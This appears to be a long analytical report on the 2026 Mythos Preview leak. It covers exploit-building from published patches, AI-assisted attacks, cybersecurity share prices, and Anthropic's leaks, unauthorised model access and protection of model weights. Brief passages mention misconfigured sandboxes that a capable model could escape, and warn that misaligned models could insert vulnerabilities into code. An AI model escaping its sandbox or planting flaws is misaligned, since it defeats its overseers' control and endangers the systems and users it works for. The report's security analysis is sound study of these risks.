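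Attackers do not seem to have taken advantage of the extra disclosures, which was a real risk because every disclosure also reveals where a flaw is. But Mosk could not show that Mythos Preview had prevented attacks. If it had, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall, because companies would be removing flaws before attackers found them. The number had not fallen, but attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-day attacks of mid-2026 before the launch, so it was too early to expect much change.

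The counts are also small. In the main study period, attackers exploited 59 Glasswing flaws and eight Chinese ones within three months of disclosure, and Mosk called the lower share suggestive but not established. The comparison of numbers covers only flaws disclosed through the end of May. It can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

### Patches as clues for attackers

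Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches. This is a serious gap, because AI also helps attackers work out what a patch repairs, which used to take them a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such exploits took a month or more.

To test how much faster Mythos Preview was at building exploits, Xiao and colleagues gave it 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It built working exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla publishes patches in a public code repository before it releases the updated browser, a median of 19 days before for these 18. An attacker with Mythos Preview could have had the first exploit 18 days before users could install the patch.

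For Windows, the model got 21 patches without the source code. It built eight exploits that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of those computers and does not force a restart until day 11.

These exploits were only partial attacks. The Firefox ones worked on the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other defences, and the Windows ones required an attacker to be inside the machine already. Xiao and colleagues also tested Opus 4.8, a public model, with its safeguards off. It built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, so in June building exploits this quickly still depended largely on access to Mythos Preview.

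The study nevertheless shows a drawback of finding so many flaws at once. Each patch protects people who install it promptly and gives attackers a clue they can use against everyone else. A hospital that can restart its machines only once a month is in more danger if its suppliers publish twice as many patches and attackers can work out the flaws from them in hours. Mozilla has responded by releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

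### Known but unfixed

In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that finding flaws cheaply mainly turns unknown flaws into known but unfixed ones. Sistany therefore recommends that companies measure the share of known flaws they fix before releasing a product.

Sistany's best evidence concerns the organisations that install patches, not the companies that write them. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, organisations fully fixed 26% of flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so organisations were already falling behind on patching.

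The security company Qualys found that half the flaws organisations fixed still took nine days or less, while the workload had grown by 78%. Organisations were fixing flaws as fast as before, but they fixed a smaller share of them. This is a reason for caution about Mosk's finding on repair speed, which is also based only on flaws that were fixed.

The flaws left unfixed may be worse than average, because teams tend to do the easy repairs first. That leaves mistakes in a program's basic design, which are hard to correct and often useful to attackers. Sistany admits there are exceptions, such as memory errors in programs that open files from strangers, which are usually easy to fix and which attackers prize. A company's list of confirmed, unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, because it saves an attacker the work of searching.

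AI might relieve the shortage by writing patches as well. Anthropic said in May that customers of its Claude Security tool had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source developers had patched from Claude's reports by November. Sistany expects less from this because much of the work is testing a change, adapting it to older versions and getting customers to upgrade. No published breakdown of repair costs settles this, but Anthropic's figures suggest AI can speed up repairs a lot when a company controls both the code and the computers that run it.

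### Did the wave arrive?

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using programs, originally built by security professionals for authorised tests, that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. They combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

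The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without such tools. But it also said that attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were noisy and so fairly easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

This is only part of what Anthropic had predicted. In the draft, Anthropic warned of models that would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", and the NCSC described attackers finding forgotten passwords and unprotected systems more quickly. Project Glasswing could do little about such lapses, because no patch from Microsoft or Google will protect a company that leaves a digital key on a public website.

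In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that the following months could bring an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were discovering many more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

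On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised them to connect less equipment to the internet and install patches within hours.

How much time defenders have left depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without being monitored by the developer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. By that estimate, attackers would have had something comparable to Mythos Preview, which was announced on 7 April, by October or early November.

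This date is uncertain because a model can lag more in one skill than in another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models' ability to write exploits, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model from June, scored 21.4 to Mythos Preview's 57.2. If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, however, the head start was ending just as Anthropic updated its dashboard on 2 November, when more than 4,400 reported flaws were still unpatched.

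## The fall in cybersecurity shares

Fortune's reports appeared late on Thursday 26 March, more than six hours after the stock market had closed. Investors first reacted on Friday morning, when shares in many American security companies fell by several percent. By early June, CrowdStrike's share price was about twice its closing price that Friday.

### Prices on 27 March

Much of the fall happened in electronic trading before the market opened at 9.30am. Digital Today listed pre-market falls of 3.9% to 6.0% for six security companies. Prices dropped further during the morning and then partly recovered.

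| Company | What it mainly sells | Before the open | About 11.15am | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Software that detects attacks on computers | −6.0% | −5.4% | −7.8% | −5.7% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and other network protection | −4.6% | −5.5% | −8.2% | About −6% |
| Zscaler | Checks on traffic between staff and the internet | −4.7% | −5.6% | −9.5% | About −6% |
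| Tenable | Tools that find known flaws in customers' systems | Not reported | −8.3% | Over −13% | About −9% |

The 11.15am figures come from Sharecast's *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives the lowest points, and Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, relaying Bloomberg, report the same lows for all but Tenable. CrowdStrike's closing figure is based on the daily prices in Options Analysis Suite's *CRWD Options History* (2026), which show a fall from $392.33 to $369.95. The other closing figures are less reliable because they come from Claw Times, a minor website relaying CNBC.

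The sector as a whole probably fell by about 4.5%. Claw Times gives that figure for the iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares in many security companies. AllMind's *Cybersecurity Companies' Stocks Fall as Anthropic Tests Powerful New Model* gives the same figure for the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, so one of them may have confused the two funds. AllMind and VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* agree that the Global X fund closed at its lowest since November 2023.

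### How much of the fall was unusual?

The stock market as a whole fell that Friday. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, lost 108.31 points and closed at 6,368.85, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). It was the index's fifth losing week in a row. Investors were worried about the war in Iran, and American crude oil rose 5.4% to $99.51 a barrel, according to *Weekly Wrap* (2026), a market summary from Briefing.com.

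Economists allow for this by calculating an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that its usual relation to the market does not predict:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

Here *R* is the share's return that day and *M* is the market's. *β* (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is its usual return on a day when the market does not move. Over one day *α* is normally tiny, so this example sets it to zero. Lightyear's *CrowdStrike Holdings/$CRWD* gives CrowdStrike a beta of 1.09, so the share usually falls about 1.09% when the market falls 1%.

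The S&P 500 had closed at 6,477.16 on Thursday, so its return was −108.31 ÷ 6,477.16 = −1.67%. The predicted return for CrowdStrike was therefore 1.09 × −1.67% = −1.82%. Its actual return was −5.70%, which leaves an abnormal return of about −3.9%. The general fall in the market thus accounts for nearly a third of CrowdStrike's fall. The beta of 1.07 in CapEdge's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Share Price* gives almost the same answer.

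The choice of comparison matters more, because software companies did much worse than the S&P 500 that day. A large fund of software shares lost 3.6%. If CrowdStrike normally moves one for one with that fund, its unexplained fall shrinks to 2.1 percentage points. The security funds fell 4.5%, only about one percentage point more than the software fund. But this comparison may understate the leak's effect, because news of a powerful new model could also have pushed down other software shares.

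### Why one day cannot isolate the leak

CrowdStrike's recent volatility implied a typical daily move of about 2.9%, so its abnormal fall of 3.9% on the day after the leak was large but not extraordinary. On 24 March, two days before the first outside report on Mythos, CrowdStrike fell 5.2% while the S&P 500 lost only 0.4%. By the same calculation, its abnormal return that day was −4.7%, worse than on the day after the leak.

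On the Thursday before the leak, CrowdStrike rose 2.0% while the S&P 500 fell 1.7%, an abnormal gain of about 3.9%. Its abnormal fall on Friday almost exactly cancelled that gain. Some of Friday's sellers may have been reacting a day late to the news from Iran.

The best evidence that the leak mattered is that security shares fell together within hours of Fortune's reports, and by more than software shares in general. The leak very likely caused part of the fall, but the prices cannot show how much.

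Researchers measure such effects with event studies, which estimate a company's normal returns from an earlier period and test whether its returns around a dated announcement were different. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the period around the announcement must be short enough to contain no other important news. 27 March does not meet this condition because other important news came out that day. Event studies also measure only what investors expect an event to cost, and those expectations may be wrong.

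Nobody appears to have published an event study of the leak, but two studies of other AI news show how one might be done. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) combines 29 releases of leading models, so that unrelated news on any one date matters less. Over the three days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI returned about 1.1 percentage points more on average than the least exposed. For 36 releases from less prominent developers, the gap was only about 0.3 points.

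*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) instead compares groups of companies around several pieces of AI news in early 2026. On 24 February, the sharpest falls were among companies that earn money by maintaining old software, the group that AI most directly threatened. There were only eight such companies, and the study calls its results exploratory. The same approach could compare companies that find flaws with companies that stop attacks, since investors had reason to expect different things from the two.

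### Would AI replace security companies or bring them customers?

News reports gave two main reasons for the selling. Digital Today described a worry that AI companies would sell security tools themselves, taking customers from existing companies and forcing them to cut prices. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova gave the other reason, taken from Bloomberg, that hackers could use the new model to get past existing defences. Customers might then stop paying for products that no longer worked.

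The second worry also supports the opposite conclusion, because a company that expects more attacks might spend more on security. Analysts at the investment bank Stephens took this view. One of them, Todd Weller, said that the market was misinterpreting the news and that the lower prices were an opportunity to buy. According to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026), Stephens said that the "cyber capabilities" in the reports meant possible misuse by attackers, not an ability to replace security products. The bank called AI a "cyber threat accelerant".

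A portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments similarly asked why the best security companies would not be the ones to fight such a threat. The manager had a financial interest in the argument, because the manager's funds owned shares in Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Fortinet. Peter Weed of Bernstein made the narrower point that Anthropic was also trying to stop hackers from using its product, as any responsible developer would.

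The bank Berenberg argued that Claude's security features mostly help programmers avoid flaws while writing code, a segment that makes up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Most of the rest protects computers and networks while they are running. A Palo Alto Networks firewall, for example, is still useful when the program behind it contains fewer flaws. Berenberg accepted that the news was bad for companies that manage vulnerabilities, such as Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, but called the wider fall "harsh".

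Berenberg estimated that the industry would lose 1.2% of its sales if Anthropic took the entire code-security segment, yet the security funds fell 4.5% in a day. But Berenberg based its estimate on the tools Claude already had, and expected only "incremental" advances from the new model. In the draft, Anthropic had called Mythos far ahead of every other model at hacking. An AI that can plan and carry out an attack might eventually learn to detect one too, which would threaten far more than 1.2% of the industry's sales.

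Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, fell more than CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which fits Berenberg's distinction. But Okta also fell by more than 7%, even though it manages employees' logins, a job that neither Fortune nor the analysts had suggested Claude was about to do. Some investors were probably selling shares across the sector without considering what each company did.

Some people may also have confused the leak with earlier news. The broker XTB, in *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), explained the fall by describing Claude Code Security, a tool Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier.

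### The fall in February

Anthropic announced Claude Code Security at 1pm New York time on 20 February, and security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The tool searches a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) explains that programmers usually search for flaws with software that checks code against a database of known kinds of flaw.

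CrowdStrike ended the day nearly 8% lower and Okta more than 9% lower, while Palo Alto Networks lost only 1.5%, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall*. The following Monday, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell nearly 10%, and Tenable and Netskope each fell 12%, according to B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), citing CNBC's figures. By Tuesday's close, CrowdStrike had lost nearly 17% since the announcement.

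This was about three times its fall after the leak, even though the new tool could not do CrowdStrike's main job. Quinn noted that the tool had no real-time security functions, so it could not spot an intruder on a company's network. An analyst quoted by Stocktwits did not consider it a competitor to any company they covered.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. Claude Code Security was a product that customers could soon buy, while the leak concerned a model that few people could use and that might create more work for security companies. Investors had also had five weeks to think about AI and security, and may already have sold some of their most vulnerable shares. CrowdStrike's shares, however, had recovered considerably in between, rising 15% from 2 to 12 March.

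### From Project Glasswing to the May rally

CrowdStrike recovered from the leak within days. The table compares its later share price with the price just before Fortune's reports.

| Date | Price | Change since 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March, the day after the leak | $369.95 | −6% |
| 31 March | $389.96 | −1% |
| 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing | $426.51 | +9% |
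| 9 April | $394.68 | +1% |
| 3 June | $747.61 | +91% |

Equibles' *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* gives the price for 8 April. By then investors knew that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Project Glasswing's launch partners, which made it harder to see Anthropic simply as a competitor. But most of CrowdStrike's recovery to its pre-leak price came in March, before Glasswing was announced, so the project cannot explain all of the rebound.

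The shares fell again on 9 April. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported closing falls of 7.5% for CrowdStrike, 3.9% for Palo Alto Networks and 11.4% for Zscaler. News reports attributed the falls to Anthropic's account of how good Mythos Preview was at finding and exploiting flaws. The wider market rose that day, so CrowdStrike's abnormal fall was larger than 7.5%, roughly twice as large as after the leak. The timing is weaker evidence of a link than it was in February, because Anthropic had published its account two days earlier and CrowdStrike had closed well above its pre-leak price in the meantime.

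Shares in some companies fell again the next day, 10 April, when Cloudflare lost more than 13%. Security shares then rose for six weeks, according to a Benzinga report carried by Webull. By 21 May, the Global X fund had gained 26% that month. Another security fund, HACK, had gained 17%, its largest monthly rise since its launch in 2014.

*CrowdStrike Sinks 9% as Earnings Beat Falls Short of Lofty Expectations* (Moadel, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's share price for 3 June. Expectations had risen so high that good results no longer satisfied investors. The shares fell about 7% on 4 June because the company's forecasts disappointed investors, even though Mythos had increased demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

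The rally counts against the idea that a stronger Mythos was simply bad for security companies. Evidence of the model's hacking ability became much stronger between March and June, which should have pushed prices down further if investors had been right to sell at the first hint of that ability. Instead CrowdStrike's share price nearly doubled, while the S&P 500 rose by about 17%, so Stephens's advice to buy looks very good in hindsight.

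Those who sold on 27 March may still have had good reason to. They did not know that Anthropic would invite security companies to be its partners, or how long it would keep the model from attackers. CrowdStrike's shares may also have risen for reasons largely unrelated to Mythos. The company was one of the sector's great successes, and others did less well. In mid-April, SentinelOne's shares were still down about 4% over the previous month, according to Webull's *Cybersecurity Stocks Rebound After Selloff, But Losses Persist Across The Sector*.

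Sales are better evidence than share prices of whether AI was taking customers away. In November CrowdStrike reported quarterly revenue 28.3% higher than a year earlier. Its net new annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions added minus those lost, had grown by 58%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). The article attributes the growth to customers buying more of their security products from one company, so fear of AI attacks was not necessarily the cause. Still, a company that AI was replacing would be unlikely to grow this much. The figures don't cover Tenable and other companies that sell vulnerability management, where Berenberg thought AI was a real threat.

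By December, investors seemed to treat security companies as safer from AI than other software companies. On the morning of 3 December, five large security companies opened between 10.6% and 13.5% higher, while the business software company Salesforce fell 11%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%* (2026) described investors moving money from other software companies to security companies, but did not identify the news behind the shift.

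### Could someone have traded on the files early?

The Mythos post may have been readable for 13 days before Fortune reported it. Anthropic was a private company, so its shares were not traded on the stock market, but an early reader could have bet against CrowdStrike or Tenable. Lawyers call using one company's confidential information to trade another's shares "shadow trading". It is unclear whether that idea would cover a stranger who found a file on a public server, and no regulator has publicly raised the question about this leak.

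Such a trader would also have had to guess how other investors would react, which is difficult. *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) tests whether the companies most similar to one in the news are the ones whose shares move. When the drug company Merck agreed to buy Acceleron Pharma, five of seven similar companies fell relative to the market. The two that rose were not among the most similar. An early reader of the Mythos post who reasoned as Stephens did would have bought security shares and lost money on 27 March.

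Options trading shows no obvious sign that anyone bet against CrowdStrike with advance knowledge of the leak. A put option gains value when a share price falls, so someone expecting bad news might buy one. Investors traded 12,921 CrowdStrike puts on 26 March, well below the month's daily average of about 19,900, and 34,660 the next day. A small bet could easily go unnoticed in these figures, which do not cover options on other security companies.

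## What the leak showed about security at AI companies

Someone who read the Mythos post early could at most have traded on the news. By 7 April, outsiders had also obtained Claude Code's source code and gained access to Mythos Preview itself on the day Anthropic announced the model. These incidents show that Anthropic's checks on what it published and on its suppliers were weak in the spring of 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how well it guards its models' weights, whose theft would do far more harm.

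### What an AI company has to protect

The table lists five things an AI company wants to keep from outsiders, roughly from the least harmful loss to the most harmful.

| Asset | What an outsider could do with it | Can the company limit the damage later? | Exposed at Anthropic in spring 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing drafts | Learn about products early | Mostly, because the news soon goes stale | Yes, reported on 26 March |
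| Product source code | Copy features and look for weak points | Partly, by changing the code | Yes, on 31 March |
| Access to a restricted model | Use the model on the company's computers | Yes, by cutting off access | Yes, from 7 April |
| Research methods | Build better models | Hardly | Some, within the source code |
| Model weights | Run the model indefinitely without safeguards | No | No known case |

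Weights are at the bottom because a thief could use them almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, says GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief would pay only the running cost. The developer also couldn't monitor the thief's use, ban an account or block a request for an exploit. Weights have leaked before, though not from Anthropic. RAND cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one of which was among the strongest of its day.

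*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines research methods as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who stole methods that halved its training costs would save roughly eight months of typical progress, and could use the methods again for its next model.

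Whether methods or weights matter more depends on who steals them. A criminal gang with Mythos Preview's weights could rent computers and start looking for flaws, but it lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow a training recipe. A state-backed laboratory that has all three might prefer the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single model.

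### What the March exposure tested

The Mythos drafts belong in the top row. Their exposure showed that Anthropic's staff did not understand the settings of an outside supplier's software and that nobody at the company had checked those settings.

The exposure did not test the protections around the model's weights, because nobody had to steal a password, get past an encrypted connection or persuade an employee to approve a download.

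### The Claude Code leaks

The leak of 31 March was more serious. Claude Code lets a Claude model read a programmer's files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic distributes the program through npm, a public registry where programmers download software, and normally includes only the finished version. One update also included the original source code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

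The leaked code was for Claude Code's harness, including the instructions that limit what the model may do, and contained no model weights. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that it revealed unreleased features and internal data on how models performed. Roy Paz, one of the two researchers who found the Mythos files, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers work around its safeguards. Competitors could also study how the harness worked, and CPO Magazine reported that programs derived from it were already appearing on GitHub.

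Nolan thought this leak could do more damage than the exposure of the drafts, which seems right. The Mythos post lost most of its value as a secret once Anthropic announced the model, but a competitor can learn from half a million lines of working code for months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also count harnesses among the research methods worth protecting, so the leak belongs a little further down the table than the label "product source code" suggests.

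Somebody mistakenly packaged an internal debugging file with the update. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* describes it as a 59.8-megabyte source map, the same kind of file that exposed Apple's App Store code in November. The file pointed to an archive of the full source code, which Anthropic kept in online storage that did not require a login. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, spotted the file at 4.23am New York time and posted the download link.

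Nolan writes instead that Anthropic appeared to have uploaded all the original code directly to npm. If The Deep Dive is right, Anthropic made two mistakes, and one was much like the website exposure, since in both cases the company kept confidential files in storage that anyone could read.

Paz thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Large companies usually check code several times before release, Paz said, but at Anthropic a single wrong setting or click seemed to have been enough to cause the leak. Anthropic told Fortune that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards. It called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the leak exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and that it was introducing measures to prevent another.

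"Not a security breach" is fair in that nobody broke in. But Anthropic's defence of its process is awkward, because if staff followed the normal procedure and the code still went out, the procedure had no effective check for this mistake. If Paz was right, there was a check, but someone could skip it.

Anthropic also had good reason for such a check, because in February 2025 an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. The company withdrew that version and took the code down. Thirteen months later, it made much the same mistake with a far more popular product.

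### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

A handful of unauthorised people got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later. They belonged to a private online forum, which The Next Web describes as a Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which cites Bloomberg's report.

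The group had been using the model regularly and still had access when Bloomberg published. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), so there is little reason to doubt that the access was real. The source also said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, which is harder to verify, though Anthropic could presumably check its own records. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, also citing Bloomberg, added that the group may have reached other Anthropic models.

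Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. This is consistent with Bloomberg's account, because people can use a model through a vendor's systems without having access to the computers that store its weights.

The incident still mattered more than the loss of drafts or code, because a restricted release gives defenders a head start only if Anthropic knows who is using the model. The company's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that it learned about the group from Bloomberg, after the group had used the model regularly for two weeks.

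David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a leak was bound to happen. Thousands of people probably had access through the partner organisations, and each new partner added more. Lindner concluded that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, but the fear is reasonable because a foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a group of hobbyists and could recruit a contractor of its own.

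*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security teams, concludes that companies should look harder at the security of their AI suppliers and contractors, because the group that gained access used ordinary, well-known techniques. The website leak also involved an outside supplier's software, but it happened because Anthropic had set the software up incorrectly.

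### How Anthropic says it protects the weights

On the day the group got in, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which lists ten notable controls protecting its model weights. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, which attackers can't easily trick them into giving away, and their computers run only approved programs. The company's systems also refuse requests from unapproved devices or network locations, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to get in.

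Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Mythos-sized weights take up several terabytes, so this slows a thief down considerably. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes would take more than two days, during which someone might notice. Copying a 60-megabyte file, about the size of the one in the Claude Code leak, would take six seconds. The limit therefore does almost nothing to protect source code, and even less to protect a research idea that fits in an email.

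Anthropic says the programme is meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It is not meant to stop states that can combine several unknown flaws into one attack, or "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

RAND's five security levels for model weights describe what a more determined defence would require. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define the levels, each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

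| Level | Attackers that the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND offers its security levels as guidance rather than certification, so placing a company on them takes some guesswork. Anthropic's stated aim is close to SL3 for outside attackers but below it for insiders. The account of its controls comes from Anthropic itself, so it doesn't establish whether the company achieves that aim.

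The gap between SL3 and SL5 matters a great deal for a model like Mythos Preview. A state that stole the weights would get the attacking ability Anthropic was trying to keep from it, and no later change to Project Glasswing could undo the theft. Excluding attackers who can chain unknown flaws together is also a problem, because Mythos Preview can itself find and combine such flaws. As comparable models spread, criminal groups may become able to attack in ways Anthropic had associated with states.

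Anthropic could not simply have bought SL5 protection. In 2024 RAND thought that existing products and standard methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into detailed requirements for data centres. AI developers may also need to change some ordinary habits first. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, but expected this to become rarer. The speaker was describing the industry, not Anthropic in particular.

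### Do small leaks predict large ones?

One reading of the spring's events is that Anthropic was careless throughout. Within two weeks it exposed drafts, then source code, then a restricted model, and it had already leaked source code the year before. The other reading is that companies run their websites separately from the systems that hold model weights, with different staff and much lighter rules, so an error in one is almost no evidence of weakness in the other.

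The disagreement is over whether companies that leak drafts also tend to guard their weights badly. Suppose half of all AI companies guard their weights badly, and 60% of those companies leak drafts or code in a given year, compared with 40% of the rest. Out of 100 companies, 30 that guard their weights badly and 20 that guard them well would then have a leak, so learning of a leak would raise the chance that a company guards its weights badly from 50% to 60%. Three leaks with unrelated causes would raise it to about 77%. If the leaks shared a cause, such as a rushed product launch, the figure would be closer to 60%.

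These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If companies that protect their model weights well leaked drafts as often as companies that protect them badly, even ten leaks would be no evidence about how well a company protects its weights.

A company can sensibly protect some assets more strictly than others, because protecting everything equally would be wasteful. Requiring two people to approve every change to a blog post, for example, would make publishing very slow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might protect its weights at the fourth of their security levels and its methods only at the second. None of the three incidents in 2026 involved a failure of the controls Anthropic lists for weights, and the known facts fit the company's statements that its core systems were unaffected.

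But RAND's security levels make it harder to treat the protection of weights as completely separate from the protection of other systems. The levels are meant to protect weights, yet they include measures for other sensitive systems because attackers often start with an easier target. At SL2, where RAND describes the main concern as leaving no "blind spots", a company should already be monitoring how its systems are configured, training staff about configuration errors, reviewing its suppliers' security and following a recognised standard for secure software development. Each of Anthropic's incidents fell within one of these areas, so the company had gaps at SL2 while aiming for roughly SL3.

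Outsiders also seem to have noticed all three incidents before Anthropic did. Any large company will sometimes make something public through a wrong setting, but one that regularly checks for such errors should find some itself. Perhaps Anthropic does, and the public hears only about those it misses. But an attacker who had quietly copied the weights would be much less likely than Fortune or Bloomberg to tell the company.

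Anthropic wrote in its *Alignment Risk Update* that it had found errors in its "training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes" while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks for that model, but said they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable ones. As well as the website, Anthropic had sometimes misconfigured its sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where a model's actions run during training and tests, in ways that it said could let a model as skilled as Mythos Preview escape.

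This makes the first reading somewhat more plausible but doesn't show that a thief could have taken the weights. Escaping from a sandbox is only one step, and the other controls would still be obstacles. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the admission, because companies that say nothing about their errors may make just as many.

The leaks are more informative about the security of research methods than of model weights. Weights are a few enormous files that a company can secure in one place, while methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain these methods. The 20 experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could often succeed by exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures. Like drafts, source code and contractors' accounts, the places where methods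 are kept are ordinary parts of office life. If Anthropic handled an internal paper on training the way it handled the Mythos post, a competitor could have read the paper.

Anthropic blamed people for both March leaks, but its growing reliance on Claude could change the kinds of error it makes. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code, and that misaligned models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". The company also warned that it could lose visibility into some of its own operations. In April, people still reviewed code before it entered Anthropic's shared codebases, and a Claude model looked for obvious security flaws. If the amount of code grows faster than the number of reviewers, Claude will do more of this checking.

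### Checks that would have caught the mistakes

Security well below SL5 would have been enough to prevent these incidents. The controls in the table are common, and Anthropic already used versions of some of them to protect its weights.

| Incident | Control that could have prevented it | Control that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Website drafts | Private storage by default | Regular scans for files readable without a login |
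| Claude Code source | A list of the files allowed in each release | An alarm when a release is unusually large |
| Access to Mythos Preview | Access only for named people on approved devices | Alerts about unfamiliar users |

Private storage by default is the simplest of these, and a scan for exposed files would be a useful second check. A program without a company login tries to open every file in the store and reports any it can read that aren't on a list of published material. On Anthropic's store it would have reported almost 3,000 files, most of them old banners and logos, so somebody might have ignored the results. The scan would have worked better if Anthropic had first deleted its unused images or moved its unpublished posts elsewhere. If The Deep Dive's account is right, the same scan of Anthropic's other online storage could also have found the archive of Claude Code's source.

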